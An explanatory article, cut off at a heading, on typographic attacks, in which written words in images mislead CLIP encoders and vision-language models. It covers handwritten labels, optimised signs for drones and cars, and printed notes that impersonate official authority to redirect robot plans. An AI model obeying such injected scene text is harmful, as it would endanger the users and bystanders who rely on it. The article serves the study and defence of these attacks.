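# Adversarial text in scenes: how written words mislead vision-language and document-reading models

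## How machines read text in a scene, and how that text can mislead them

A scene-text attack places written words where a camera or scanner will pick them up, in order to mislead the computer system that interprets the image. The words can be on a sticker, a road sign, a package or a printed page. *SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025), a collection of photographs for testing such systems, includes a clock beside a sticky note with "taxi" handwritten on it. A model that has to choose between "clock" and "taxi" gives "clock" 12.4 per cent and "taxi" 87.6 per cent.

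Researchers mostly call this a typographic attack, and they have studied it since at least 2021. *QuISE* (2026) summarises work from that year in which Gabriel Goh and colleagues showed that a misleading label could override the depicted object in a model called CLIP. Models of that type are now part of systems that answer questions about photographs and choose actions for drones and cars, so a misleading word can cause a wrong answer or a wrong action. How the word misleads a system depends on how the system reads text, which is commonly in one of three ways.

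### Three ways of reading

Optical character recognition, or OCR, converts text in an image into characters. It usually works in two steps. A detector searches the image for regions that look like writing and draws a box around each. A recogniser then converts the contents of each box into a string, such as the seven characters of a number plate. Other software may check the string against a format, a dictionary or a database. None of these steps interprets what the words mean, and users such as car parks and accounts departments need only the string.

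An image-text encoder produces no characters at all. CLIP, which OpenAI released in January 2021, is the best-known example, and SigLIP is a later relative. CLIP consists of two neural networks. One turns an image into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers, and the other turns a phrase into a vector of the same length. OpenAI trained the pair on 400 million images with their captions, adjusting both networks so that an image and its own caption ended up close together and mismatched pairs ended up far apart. To classify the clock photograph, a user writes a phrase for each candidate, "a photo of a clock" and "a photo of a taxi", and compares each phrase vector *t* with the image vector *v* by cosine similarity:

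s(v, t) = (v · t) / (‖v‖ ‖t‖)

The phrase with the higher score becomes the model's answer. Percentages like those for the clock usually come from one more step, which divides the scores by a small constant, exponentiates them and rescales the results to add up to 100. A small difference in similarity can therefore produce a large difference in the percentages.

People use encoders to search image collections by description and to sort images into categories without training a classifier for them. These encoders are vulnerable because the image vector has to represent everything in the picture, including any text. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) describes the result as a bias toward the meaning of the words and away from what the picture shows.

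A vision-language model takes an image together with a question or request and answers in words. LLaVA, an open model with a published design, is typical. Its image encoder, taken from CLIP, cuts the picture into small square patches and produces a vector for each. A connecting layer converts those vectors to the size the language model uses. The language model then processes them in one sequence with the words of the user's question and produces its answer piece by piece. The companies behind the large commercial models have not published their designs, but they are probably similar. Such models describe photographs, answer questions about scanned documents and, in some robotics projects, pick the next action.

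The encoder comes first, so any confusion that lettering causes there can affect the answer. The language model adds another difficulty because it is built to respond to text. Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*, point out that a legitimate safety sign and a malicious one both reach the model as pixels, with no record of who put up either sign.

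(Names vary in this field. Westerhoff and colleagues call CLIP a VLM and keep LVLM, for large vision-language model, for systems that answer in words. Other papers use VLM for those too.)

### Four kinds of attack

A label attack names a wrong object or category, as the taxi note does. A false-statement attack asserts something untrue about the scene, for instance that a bridge is closed. An instruction attack gives an order, and works if the model follows it. In all three, the machine can read every character correctly and still go wrong. In a misreading attack, someone alters the text or the image so that the machine outputs different characters from those a person sees.

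The type of system reading the text limits which attacks are possible. Plain OCR cannot follow a written instruction, but it can copy one and pass it to another program that might. An encoder outputs only similarity scores, so it is mainly vulnerable to misleading labels. A vision-language model is vulnerable to all four kinds of attack.

*QuISE* similarly separates misleading labels, false text tailored to its context, and text that redirects a model as an instruction. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025), a study of signs aimed at drones and cars, instead classes all typographic attacks as indirect prompt injection, the security term for hostile instructions in material that a model processes for someone else. *Breaking Planner Integrity Boundary* (2026) traces such attacks to language models' failure to tell data reliably from instructions. This explains a sign with an order on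 it quite well but the taxi note badly, because a CLIP encoder takes no instructions that it could confuse with data and still picks the wrong word. The term is therefore more informative when it covers only text that acts as an instruction.

An adversarial patch is a printed pattern, usually meaningless to people, that an attacker computes to change a model's output. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes the wider family of adversarial examples as inputs that stay similar to the original but change the prediction to one the attacker chooses. Handwriting on a sticky note fits neither description well, since anyone can read it and no computation went into it. But text attacks can also involve computation. Burbano and colleagues used an optimiser to choose both the wording and the colours of their signs, and one sign that had failed began to work after only its colours were changed.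 That sign still belongs with the text attacks because people can read it and its wording matters, though some of its effect comes from the same sort of search that produces patches.

Images made to extract answers a model would otherwise refuse to give are a separate subject, because the model's own user usually supplies them and they are meant to get around the model's rules.

### Cases that strain the definitions

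Writing "POLICE" on an ordinary car is a label attack, because the word names the wrong category. Burbano and colleagues tried a version of this on a drone system that was searching for one department's patrol car, and the system picked out a civilian vehicle. But people also recognise police cars by their lettering. Without any attack, the same system had declined to confirm a real but unmarked cruiser because it lacked the department's markings. Relying on the word is fairly reasonable for a police car, but not for a clock, which can be identified by its shape.

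"Safe to land" on a crowded roof is a false statement. If the people left, the same sign would be true. But when a drone's model has to choose between two roofs, the claim does much the same work as an order, and grammar alone does not settle which of the two it is. The model's stated reason helps a little. In a simulation that used a debris-strewn roof, the model justified its choice by the clear indication that landing there was safe, which is how one uses evidence. (A stated reason is not proof of what happened inside the model.)

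Suppose an insurance company's billboard shows a stop sign with the correct colour, shape and lettering. Nothing on the billboard is false, and it isn't meant to stop traffic. If a car brakes for it, the error is in applying the sign to the road. Chang and colleagues illustrate this problem with three scenes containing the words "TURN RIGHT". In the first, the words guide the vehicle around a roadblock. In the second, they are irrelevant to its task, and in the third, following them would send it off a cliff. A model that ignored every sign would avoid the cliff but hit the roadblock.

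An honestly mistaken package label is an even harder case. If a packer accidentally puts a decaf label on a bag of regular coffee, a shop's camera system records it as decaf. The system has read the label correctly. Unlike the clock photograph, which shows the clock itself, the sealed bag gives no evidence against its label, so a shop assistant would make the same mistake.

Any of these cases would be an attack if someone caused it on purpose. NIST defines an integrity violation as "deliberate interference" that makes a system produce what the adversary wants, so by that test the coffee label and the billboard are accidents. The same billboard would be an attack if someone put it up to make cars brake, although the model's error would be identical. Chang and colleagues instead sort signs by their effect on behaviour, and they allow for misleading text that someone introduces "intentionally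 or accidentally". Looking only at the effect is enough for testing a model, but estimating risk also requires considering who would bother to cause the error.

Text in a scene can also mislead a machine by accident. In 2021 a bus-lane camera in Bath photographed a woman whose top bore the word "knitter", and the council sent a £90 fine to David and Paula Knight of Surrey, whose number plate is KN19 TER. The council waived the fine after the couple got in touch, according to The Independent's *Couple fined after bus lane camera photographs text on woman's top*. The word and the plate differ in two of seven characters, as the plate has 1 and 9 in place of I and T. The strap of the woman's bag also covered part of the word, according to The Drive's *Driver Fined After Traffic Camera Thinks Pedestrian's Shirt Is a License Plate*. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 171* files the case under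 object detection and OCR. The system probably failed at both, accepting a piece of clothing as a number plate and then misreading the characters. A British government blog post, *The camera that mistook a woman's jumper for a car* (2021), adds that the system issued the fine immediately. If someone had designed the top to get the Knights fined, this would count as a misreading attack.

### Counting successes

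Attackers differ in what they know about their target. NIST defines a black-box attack as one in which the attacker knows little or nothing about the system's internals, though they may be able to send it queries and see the replies. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its architecture and training data, and grey-box attacks lie in between. Black-box attackers can still differ widely in what they know. Burbano and colleagues call their attack black-box because the attacker never sees the model's weights, architecture or training data, but that attacker can query the model beforehand and knows its task and standing instructions. An attack with a sticky note requires no queries, and the person who writes it may have no access to the model and no knowledge of its task or instructions.

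The usual measure of an attack is its success rate, the share of trials in which the system gives the output the attacker wanted. For *n* images, where yᵢ is the output for image *i* with the attack present and yᵢ* is the attacker's target:

ASR = (1/n) Σ 1[yᵢ = yᵢ*]

The term 1[…] equals one when the two outputs match and zero otherwise.

An attack's success rate means little unless we also know how often the same output appears without the attack, because models make mistakes on their own and may answer differently when shown the same image twice. Burbano and colleagues report both rates. The rows below come from images they held back while designing their signs. GPT-4o is a commercial vision-language model and InternVL is an open one.

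| Task and model | Target output without attack | Target output with attack | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone landing, GPT-4o | 0.00% | 71.38% | 71.38 points |
| Drone landing, InternVL | 21.88% | 52.22% | 30.34 points |
| Driving, InternVL | 33.08% | 51.25% | 18.17 points |

The signs add 30 points for InternVL in landing but only 18 in driving, even though the attack's success rate is about the same in both tasks. Both driving figures also have a spread of 15 to 16 points either way, nearly as large as the 18-point effect.

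The choice of what to remove for the baseline also affects what an experiment measures. Westerhoff and colleagues left the sticky note in each photograph and covered the word with the note's own colour, so that only the writing disappeared. With the word covered, the models in their main comparison named the object correctly more than 97 per cent of the time, so few errors are likely to have had a cause other than the word. For the baseline in their trials with a small robotic car, Burbano and colleagues removed the objects that carried the signs, so their comparison measures the combined effect of the text and the object.

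Comparing success rates between studies takes even more care, because the rate can depend heavily on the number of tries, as Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) show in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. If an attack works in 1 per cent of single attempts, the chance of at least one success in 392 independent attempts is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98 per cent. A car approaching a sign takes many pictures of it, so the success rate per picture is a different quantity from the rate per approach. The formula may not apply exactly in this case, because successive pictures can be too alike to count as independent attempts.

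Scoring can distort the measured success rate too. When software judges whether an attack succeeded, the expected measured rate is TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α), where α is the true rate, TPR is the share of real successes that the judge counts as successes, and FPR is the share of failures that it counts as successes. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of two systems with a true rate of 50 per cent and a judge that is right 80 per cent of the time on each. The measured rates are 60 and 46 per cent because the judge overcounts successes on one system and undercounts them on the other. The clock test largely avoids this problem by asking vision-language models to reply with only (a) or (b). Chang and colleagues, whose models output whole action plans, count a success when the plan is closer to the sign's goal than to the user's request, so a plan that only partly follows the sign can count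 as a full success.

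## Words that override what an object looks like

The best-known example of a label attack comes from OpenAI's early research on CLIP, published in March 2021. When an apple had a handwritten note saying "iPod", the model classified it as an iPod. In another picture, the model classified a dog as a pizza because of the word "pizza", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans*.

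The company's researchers found the weakness while studying how the network works internally. Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, credit Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, with first noticing that it was learning to read. He suggested typographic attacks after the team discovered that CLIP was using text to classify images, and Chelsea Voss ran the tests that confirmed the attacks worked.

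### Neurons that respond to a thing and to its name

A neuron in an artificial network is a small unit whose output is high for some images and low for others. Goh and colleagues looked for the images that most raised the output of each neuron in CLIP. One neuron responded to photographs of spiders and of Spider-Man in costume, to comic-book drawings of him, and to an image of the word "spider". Another responded to the colour yellow and to images of the words "yellow", "banana" and "lemon". The team called these multimodal neurons, after cells in the human brain that respond to photographs of a particular person, sketches of that person and the written name. By contrast, a neuron that detects faces in Inception v1, an older image classifier, barely responds to drawings of faces or to text.

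If one neuron responds both to a spider and to the word "spider", its output alone doesn't show which of the two is in the picture. OpenAI's summary of its own work, *Multimodal neurons*, describes a finance neuron that responds to both piggy banks and the string "$$$". By activating that neuron with the string, the team got CLIP to classify a dog as a piggy bank. OpenAI compared the attack to an adversarial patch, except that this one needs only pen and paper.

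*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* also shows a meerkat with the word "iPod" written over it eight times. CLIP gave "iPod" 95.5 per cent and "meerkat" 0.2 per cent. "Weasel" came second with 0.5 per cent and "hamster" got 0.4 per cent, so the animal's appearance still had a slight effect on the result.

The neurons are only a partial explanation. Most of the detailed work was on one mid-sized CLIP model, and the team could interpret about three quarters of a sample of 50 neurons from its final convolutional layer. They also could not find a neuron for San Francisco, although CLIP could often recognise photographs taken there. Some concepts are evidently spread over many neurons, so a catalogue of single neurons will miss them.

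It's also debatable how much of the apple error comes from failing to see the apple. CLIP learned from captions, which often repeat words visible in the image, so "iPod" isn't an absurd caption for a photograph with "iPod" written in it. Soon after the announcement, people found that CLIP made far fewer of these errors when the caption options described both the fruit and the note, so the image vector must retain at least some information about the apple. "iPod" is still the wrong answer for someone sorting photographs by object.

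### How the word reaches the image vector

Goh and colleagues studied versions of CLIP that process images with a convolutional network. Most later versions, including the encoder in LLaVA, use a vision transformer. The transformer has a vector for each image patch and one extra vector, the class token. The class token collects information from the patches layer by layer, and its final state supplies the image vector that CLIP compares with the captions.

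The collecting is the job of attention heads, of which each layer has several. A head assigns a weight to every patch and to the class token itself, and the weights add up to 1. It then adds a weighted mixture of their contents to the class token:

contribution of a head = Σ aⱼ vⱼ

Here aⱼ is the weight on item *j* and vⱼ is what the head extracts from that item. A head that puts almost no weight on the patches containing a word can pass on almost nothing about them directly.

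In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) investigated where in CLIP models information about written words appears. They pasted wrong labels onto photographs of 100 kinds of object, then trained two simple classifiers on the class token at every layer of several models, one to name the object and the other to name the pasted word. The object classifier improved gradually across the layers, while the word classifier did badly in the early layers and improved abruptly in the second half of the network. By the last layer, the word classifier was correct more than 99 per cent of the time in every model.

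That result shows only that the class token contains the information. To find out how it gets there, Hufe and colleagues took 10,000 photographs with little writing in them, added text along the bottom edge, and measured how much of each head's attention to the patches fell on the text. Most heads showed no preference for it. In the smallest model, ViT-B, a few scored more than two standard deviations above the average. Those heads were all in the second half of the network, and the word classifier began to improve quickly only after the layers that contained them.

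The highest-scoring head in ViT-B also responded to ordinary writing. Among photographs without a pasted label, its attention to the patches was low for some and high for others, and the team found watermarks and copyright tags in the high group.

They then tested whether such heads cause the errors. In a selected group of heads, they fixed the weight on the class token at a value α and shared the remaining 1 − α among the patches in the original proportions. The attacks lost much of their effect with α near 1, when the heads take almost nothing from the image patches, and became stronger with α near 0, when the heads draw only on the patches. In one illustration with the candidate labels "firearm" and "banana", the probability of "firearm" for the same picture was 3.2 per cent at one setting and 75.4 per cent at another. The groups contained at most 10.1 per cent of a model's heads, and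 removing them makes CLIP harder to fool.

This is much better evidence than a correlation. However, the team selected a head only if removing it improved accuracy on pictures with pasted labels, which partly explains the improvement on those pictures. The gains on separate collections of photographs with real labels are more convincing because the team did not use those photographs to choose the heads.

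Another objection is that attention shows which parts of an image a head draws on, but not what information it takes from them. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, addressed this by splitting each head's output into many simpler features and collecting the images that activated each one. For some features the images looked alike, such as a group of Siamese cats, while for others they shared only similar lettering, such as "Tamron" and "Tabor". The team scored each feature by the average similarity between its images, where a low score suggests that the feature responds to writing. A second score measured how strongly image patches containing text supported the feature.

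Liu and colleagues classed the heads with the most extreme scores as lexical, meaning that they mainly carry information about writing. When the team shifted these heads' attention from the patches to the class token, accuracy on attacked images rose by up to 46.9 per cent across five CLIP variants and four test collections, while accuracy on ordinary images fell by up to 1 per cent. Two quite different ways of choosing heads have now led to much the same conclusion. The division is incomplete, because heads with middling scores remained unclassified.

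Specialised models built on CLIP have the same weakness. Hufe and colleagues added text to photographs of skin lesions and gave them to WhyLesionCLIP, a model for detecting melanoma. Accuracy fell by up to 22 per cent, and a misleading word could make the model classify a malignant lesion as benign.

### How small the difference can be

The clock with a "taxi" note shows how little the similarity scores have to move. When a user offers only two captions, the probability of "taxi" is

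p(taxi) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(s_taxi − s_clock)))

where s_taxi and s_clock are the cosine similarities of the two captions with the image and *k* is a scaling factor. For CLIP, *k* is typically about 100.

The split was 87.6 to 12.4 per cent in favour of "taxi", a ratio of about 7.06. The natural logarithm of 7.06 is 1.95, and dividing that by 100 gives a difference in cosine similarity of about 0.02. Half that difference would have given "taxi" 73 per cent, and a difference of 0.05 would have given it more than 99.

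The picture can therefore still match the clock caption well when the wrong caption gets 87.6 per cent, because the wrong one may be only very slightly ahead. Accuracy figures don't show the size of that lead either. They record only which caption scored higher, so a loss by 0.001 counts the same as a loss by 0.05.

### The sticky-note photographs

Most early tests of these attacks used existing images with words added digitally. The few collections of real photographs were small or repetitive. The largest, RTA-100, had 1,000 images but only 100 objects and 100 attack words.

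SCAM, the collection that contains the clock, has 1,162 photographs covering 660 kinds of object and 206 attack words. Of the object labels, 437 occur only once. Nine people took the photographs with nine different smartphones, in homes, shops and streets. Each photograph shows an object beside one sticky note with an unrelated English word or short phrase handwritten on it. Some are everyday words like "knife", and others, such as "no left turn", could matter for driving.

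Every photograph has two altered versions. In the clean version, the word is covered. In the synthetic version, Westerhoff and colleagues put the same word back digitally in the Roboto typeface, matching the colour of the original ink.

The test offers a choice between the object and the written word. For encoders, the researchers averaged each label over 32 caption templates, such as "a blurry photo of the clock". Guessing would score 50 per cent, so a model that scores well below that is biased towards the written word. The test is fairly narrow, since a model given a thousand labels might pick one that matches neither the object nor the word.

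Across 99 encoders, accuracy fell by an average of about 26 percentage points from the clean photographs to the photographs with handwritten words, but the drop varied widely. OpenAI's ViT-L-14-336 fell from 99.2 to 33.9 per cent, while one SigLIP model fell from 99.2 to 81.4 per cent. The table also includes vision-language models, which had to make the same choice by answering in words.

| Model | Clean | Handwritten word | Digital word |
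|---|---|---|---|
| **Image-text encoders** | | | |
| CLIP ViT-L-14-336 (OpenAI) | 99.2% | 33.9% | 26.4% |
| CLIP RN50 (OpenAI) | 97.8% | 36.6% | 22.4% |
| CLIP ViT-B-16 (LAION-2B data) | 98.7% | 69.2% | 52.3% |
| SigLIP ViT-B-16 | 99.2% | 81.4% | 75.5% |
| **Vision-language models** | | | |
| LLaVA 1.6, 7B | 97.5% | 58.4% | 61.5% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 34B | 99.0% | 84.9% | 85.1% |
| Gemma 3, 4B | 97.2% | 58.1% | 64.8% |
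| Gemma 3, 12B | 99.1% | 52.0% | 64.8% |
| Gemma 3, 27B | 97.4% | 81.7% | 83.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3% | 91.1% | 90.3% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 96.8% | 94.6% |

(The B in a model's name stands for billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it.)

The 26-point average probably understates the risk for capable encoders, because the 99 encoders include about a dozen weakly trained ones that the writing hardly affected. Encoders that got more than 90 per cent of the clean photographs right labelled the object with the handwritten word in about 31 per cent of images.

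### Training, patches and the size of the note

One weak encoder, a ViT-B-32 model trained on 128 million samples from a collection called DataComp, scored 89.8 per cent on the clean photographs and 90.6 on those with handwritten words. The same design trained on 13 billion samples from a larger DataComp set scored 98.9 on the clean photographs but only 79.3 on the handwritten ones. Most likely, the smaller training run taught the model to recognise common objects but not to read, so the words couldn't mislead it.

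The choice of training images matters as well as their number. Westerhoff and colleagues compared ViT-B-16 models trained on different image collections. Several used about a billion samples from the same pool of web images, filtered in different ways. A model trained on images whose captions overlapped with the names of common object categories scored 91.8 per cent on the handwritten notes, while one trained on images that one of OpenAI's CLIP models had rated as a good match for their captions scored 71.2 per cent.

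That second filter seems to have passed on the older model's tendency. A CLIP model scores pictures highly when the words of the caption are visible in them, so a collection filtered by CLIP probably contains many such pictures. An encoder trained on them can learn to match captions by reading. OpenAI's ViT-B-16 did far worse than either, at 39.7 per cent. The company has never released its training set, so outsiders can't check whether the same thing happened there.

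Westerhoff and colleagues also report that smaller patches make an encoder more vulnerable. Among models trained on LAION-2B, one with patches 32 pixels wide scored 74.7 per cent, one with 16-pixel patches scored 69.2, and three of the four with 14-pixel patches scored between 61.9 and 63.0. The fourth, the very large ViT-bigG, scored 70.9. It seems plausible that finer patches make letters easier to read, but the 14-pixel models also differ from the other two in size, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of patch size.

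SigLIP's results don't fit the idea either. Four versions of its ViT-B-16 use the same patch size in pixels but different image resolutions. Accuracy rose from 81.4 per cent at the standard resolution to 85.7 at the highest, even though each patch covers a smaller part of the scene at higher resolution, which should make the writing easier to read. Finer detail in the letters doesn't necessarily make an encoder more vulnerable, and the patch-size effect may be specific to CLIP or to its training data.

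An encoder's overall size made no noticeable difference, but its type did. With the training data held fixed, SigLIP models averaged 75.8 per cent and CLIP models 69.0, although the comparison included only two of each.

Average accuracy fell steadily as the sticky note took up more of the photograph. But the contributors did not vary the note's size independently of other factors. A note looks large in a close-up or beside a small object, so part of the effect could come from the object or the framing.

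### What the language model adds

A vision-language model processes images through an encoder, so it might repeat the encoder's mistakes. To test this, Westerhoff and colleagues gave each model the same choice as options (a) and (b), varying which answer came first. Fewer than 1 per cent of replies broke the required format.

The LLaVA models offer the most useful comparison because they all use the same encoder, OpenAI's ViT-L-14-336. On its own, that encoder matched the written word better than the object in about two thirds of the photographs. The 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA 1.6 selected the object 58.4 per cent of the time, and the 34-billion version did so 84.9 per cent. The encoder must therefore supply enough information to identify most of the objects, even though its image vector is usually a closer match for the word.

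LLaVA's design may explain this, because its language model receives the patch vectors and doesn't rely on the class token alone. Hufe and colleagues acknowledge that patch vectors can also carry information about writing, so the heads that feed the class token can't account for everything a vision-language model does. The language model may be able to compare the patches showing a clock with those showing a note and base its answer on that comparison.

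Westerhoff and colleagues conclude that a larger language model reduces the vulnerability, but the evidence supports this only loosely. LLaVA did no better with 13 billion parameters than with 7 billion, and Gemma 3 did worse with 12 billion than with 4 billion. Both improved sharply only at their largest size. Llama 3.2 Vision, with 90 billion parameters, scored 71.0 per cent, well below the 34-billion LLaVA. That LLaVA also appears to use a language model from a different family than the 13-billion version does, so size isn't the only thing that changed.

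The two commercial models at the bottom of the table did best, and GPT-4o lost less than 3 points. Their makers have not published their sizes or encoders, so it is hard to tell why they scored well. The versions tested date from August 2024 and May 2025, and newer models may score differently.

Reading ability also seems to affect LLaVA differently from encoders. Among encoders, the ones that had apparently not learned to read were the safest. The large LLaVA, by contrast, did better than the small ones on standard reading tests and was also harder to fool. Perhaps it can both read the note and distinguish it from the object in the question. Westerhoff and colleagues cite earlier research by Kimura and colleagues that found the opposite, with better readers more susceptible, so reading well does not guarantee resistance. Adding a warning about typographic attacks to the question made little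 difference.

If the encoder were the main source of the problem, replacing it with a more resistant one should help. Westerhoff and colleagues tested this by training a new copy of the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA 1.5 with an encoder called CLIPA. On its own, CLIPA had lost only 25 points because of the handwritten notes, compared with 65 for OpenAI's encoder.

| | Original encoder | CLIPA encoder |
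|---|---|---|
| Clean photographs | 97.2% | 89.7% |
| Handwritten word | 54.7% | 45.5% |
| Difference | 42.5 points | 44.2 points |

The new copy was worse at recognising objects, and the notes reduced its accuracy by about as much as before. It also did slightly worse on general tests of image understanding, although CLIPA had beaten OpenAI's encoder by an average of 3 per cent across 38 datasets when each was tested alone.

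This result seriously challenges the idea that vision-language models simply inherit the weakness from their encoders. Earlier papers had suggested that the encoder works properly and the fault lies in how the model connects images with language. The swap fits that view, but it was one trial with one small language model, and the team did not adjust the training settings for the new encoder. The drop on clean photographs suggests that the new combination had not trained very well. Malik and colleagues did make LLaVA more resistant by giving it an encoder trained against adversarial images. So the choice of encoder can matter, but an encoder's score in isolation is a poor guide to how the complete model will behave.

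### Do pasted words behave like handwritten ones?

Most experiments paste words into images by computer because this takes much less work than writing notes and photographing them. Westerhoff and colleagues describe the pasted words as "just as effective" as photographed ones and recommend them as a reliable substitute.

The reported averages don't support the claim that handwritten and digital words are equally effective. For encoders, digital words cut accuracy by 36 points and handwritten ones by 26. The digital font, Roboto, is easier to read than most people's handwriting, which may explain the whole difference. Vision-language models showed a small difference in the other direction, with handwriting misleading them on 28 per cent of images on average and digital text on 26.

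Digital and handwritten versions of the same attack can also have different results on the same photograph. Among the better encoders, one version worked and the other failed on about 15 per cent of images. For vision-language models the figure was 19 per cent, far below the roughly 39 per cent expected from two unrelated attacks with the same success rates. But when a digital word fooled a vision-language model, the handwritten version of the same scene did so only about two thirds of the time.

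The digital substitute works well for ranking encoders. In the main comparison of ten encoders, the digital and real notes gave almost the same order, with only close neighbours changing places. However, the digital version overstates how often a real note would fool an encoder, and it predicts the outcome for a particular object and word poorly. These results cover one typeface on a photographed note, and words pasted across a picture in large capitals could have different effects.

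### Letting a model choose the words

SCAM's contributors chose words unrelated to the object. An attacker would probably do better with a word whose caption already has a similarity score close to the correct caption's. Before anyone adds writing to the scene, each wrong caption scores lower than the correct one, and the writing has to make up the difference. For a photograph of a Siamese cat, that difference is much smaller for "Burmese cat" than for "truck".

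Qraitem and colleagues developed this idea in *Vision-LLMs Can Fool Themselves with Self-Generated Typographic Attacks* (2024). In the simpler attack, a model identifies the category most similar to the correct one, and the attacker writes that category's name on the image. In the other, a more capable vision-language model proposes a wrong category and a short description to make it convincing. Both attacks were more effective than randomly chosen words, and text devised with one model also worked on others. Tests that use similar categories need a careful baseline, because a model is more likely to confuse two breeds of cat even without added text.

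A well-chosen word can still look out of place. SceneTAP, which Cao and colleagues presented at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2025, also plans where the text should go and what it should look like. A language model first examines the scene and the question that the target will have to answer. It decides on a misleading text and picks a surface where writing would seem natural. An image generator then paints the text into that part of the picture so that the lettering suits its surroundings. The researchers also printed some of the results, placed them in real scenes and photographed them again, and the text still misled models including GPT-4o. (Burbano and colleagues later used SceneTAP as a point of comparison for their own signs.)

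Repetition can also give an attack away, since a moderator or a simple filter can spot 500 uploaded pictures that all carry the same word. *Typographic Attacks in a Multi-Image Setting* (2025) therefore considers how to attack a set of images without using any text twice. Some words are stronger than others and some images are harder to attack, so it is wasteful to use the strongest word on an image that almost any word would make the model misread. The method that worked best paired words with images according to their similarity in CLIP, and the pairings also helped against InstructBLIP, a vision-language model.

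All of these attacks use text with a relevant meaning, but *Web Artifact Attacks Disrupt Vision Language Models* (2025) describes attacks that don't need it. Photographs on the web often contain brand names, logos and watermarks, and some of these appear far more often with certain subjects than with others. A model trained on such images can learn the association, even if the mark has no obvious connection with the subject. The researchers searched for marks that pushed a model towards a chosen wrong answer. They found logos and fragments of text that did this without naming the target category, and many also worked on models that weren't used in the search.

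OpenAI's dollar signs were an early example of text that misleads a model without naming the wrong object, since "$$$" doesn't spell "piggy bank". A logo with no lettering exploits the same kind of learned association, though it isn't strictly a text attack. Both are harder to catch, because a filter that searches images for the names of wrong objects would miss them.

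## Signs that give false information or orders

In the clock photograph, the written word competes with the object beside it. Text can also affect a model's judgement of a whole scene, such as which roof is safe for a drone, or suggest what a robot should do next. Vision-language models can be misled in both ways because they produce reasons and plans as well as object names.

### How a sign can work as an order

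The language model receives a user's typed instructions and the instructions printed on a sign in the same input sequence, and its training determines how much weight it gives each.

The developer's software tags each part of a chat model's input as coming from the developer (the system prompt), the user or an outside tool such as a web search. Developers train models to give these sources different degrees of authority. But a camera picture often arrives in the same message as the user's question, so the words on a stranger's sign are also tagged as coming from the user.

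Models don't follow the tags reliably even when the tags are correct. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, trained a simple classifier to recognise role tags from a language model's internal activity. They used identical passages inside different tags, so the classifier could learn only the effect of the tag. When they applied it to a conversation about gardening, the style of the writing evidently mattered more than the tag. The passages in which the model reasoned to itself scored 85 per cent as "reasoning" with the correct tags, 83 per cent with no tags, and 85 per cent when the whole conversation was inside user tags.

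This confusion also predicted whether attacks would work. In 1,000 attempts to make an AI agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2 per cent in the group with the least confusion to 70 per cent in the group with the most. All of this involved typed text, so lettering in a photograph may behave differently. OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that prompt injection can probably never be ruled out completely, according to The Decoder's *A printed sign can hijack a self-driving car*.

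A sign may have less authority over a model than the user does. In *Render Before Reading*, Zhang, Baroian and colleagues (2026) gave six models pairs of incompatible instructions, such as to reply in French and to reply in German, with one typed and the other in an image of text. When a model received only one instruction, it nearly always complied, whether the instruction was typed or in an image. When it received both, it was between 2 times (Claude Haiku 4.5) and 300 times (Kimi-K2.6) as likely to follow the typed instruction as the one in the image.

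Zhang and colleagues attribute this gap to training, where models learn to follow instructions mainly from typed examples and are given images mostly to describe or answer questions about. As further evidence, they found that the gap was largely absent in models that had not yet been trained to follow instructions, and that it shrank when they trained models on harmless instructions in images.

That second result is a problem for developers, because people legitimately put requests in pictures, such as a screenshot of a question. *Seeing Through Conflicts* (2026) describes a training set with 7,192 such requests, each shown as a picture of typed text. Training rewards the model for following the request unless it conflicts with the system prompt. This could make a model follow its system prompt more reliably but also make it more likely to obey a stranger's sign.

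The preference for typed text may also protect models less than it seems to, because an attacker can often avoid directly contradicting the typed request. If a drone operator asks for the safer of two roofs, a sign that labels one of them safe offers an answer without contradicting the request. The experiment with French and German did not test this situation.

### Printed notes beside a robot arm

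In *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*, Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026) compared different kinds of note on the same task. They photographed a robot's worktable from above, with three coloured baskets and some plastic fruit and vegetables. A model received the photograph and a command, such as "put a fruit in the blue basket", and had to reply with an item, a basket and a short reason. The team tried 20 printed notes in the same position on the table, with three arrangements of objects, three versions of the command and ten repetitions of each combination. They tested only the model's plans and did not move the robot's arm.

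GPT-4o produced the plan the attacker wanted in 27.0 per cent of trials, Gemini 2.5 Flash in 29.4 per cent and Qwen3-VL-32B in 5.0 per cent. When the note was a friendly greeting, none of them ever did.

Notes that looked like ordinary workplace labels never worked, but those that imitated official messages from the system, an operator or a safety authority worked in 57 to 80 per cent of trials with GPT-4o and 63 to 80 per cent with Gemini, depending on the command. This fits the finding that models infer authority from style, although Samarakoon and colleagues did not examine the models' internal activity.

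A more explicit command did not protect the models. Notes with a different sorting rule always failed when the command only named a basket. When the command spelled out the full sorting rule, they succeeded in 38 per cent of trials with Gemini and 20 per cent with GPT-4o. The team suggests that stating a rule gives the note something to replace. Alternatively, a note about sorting may have seemed relevant because the longer command asked the model to sort everything on the table.

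The model's stated reason mentioned the note in 99.9 per cent of the 1,105 successful attacks. The team concludes that models read the notes and knowingly defer to them. A keyword search of stated reasons can't establish this, but it does make it unlikely that the models missed the notes.

The team also argues that Qwen resisted mostly by overlooking the notes and that it always complied when it mentioned one, but their figures contradict the second claim. Qwen resisted in about 1,710 trials, and in roughly 345 of those (20.2 per cent) it mentioned the note and rejected it. It complied in only 90. So Qwen complied in about a fifth of the trials in which it mentioned the note, compared with 58 per cent for Gemini and 77 per cent for GPT-4o. It seems to have been better at rejecting notes as well as less likely to mention them.

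### How CHAI searches for a sign

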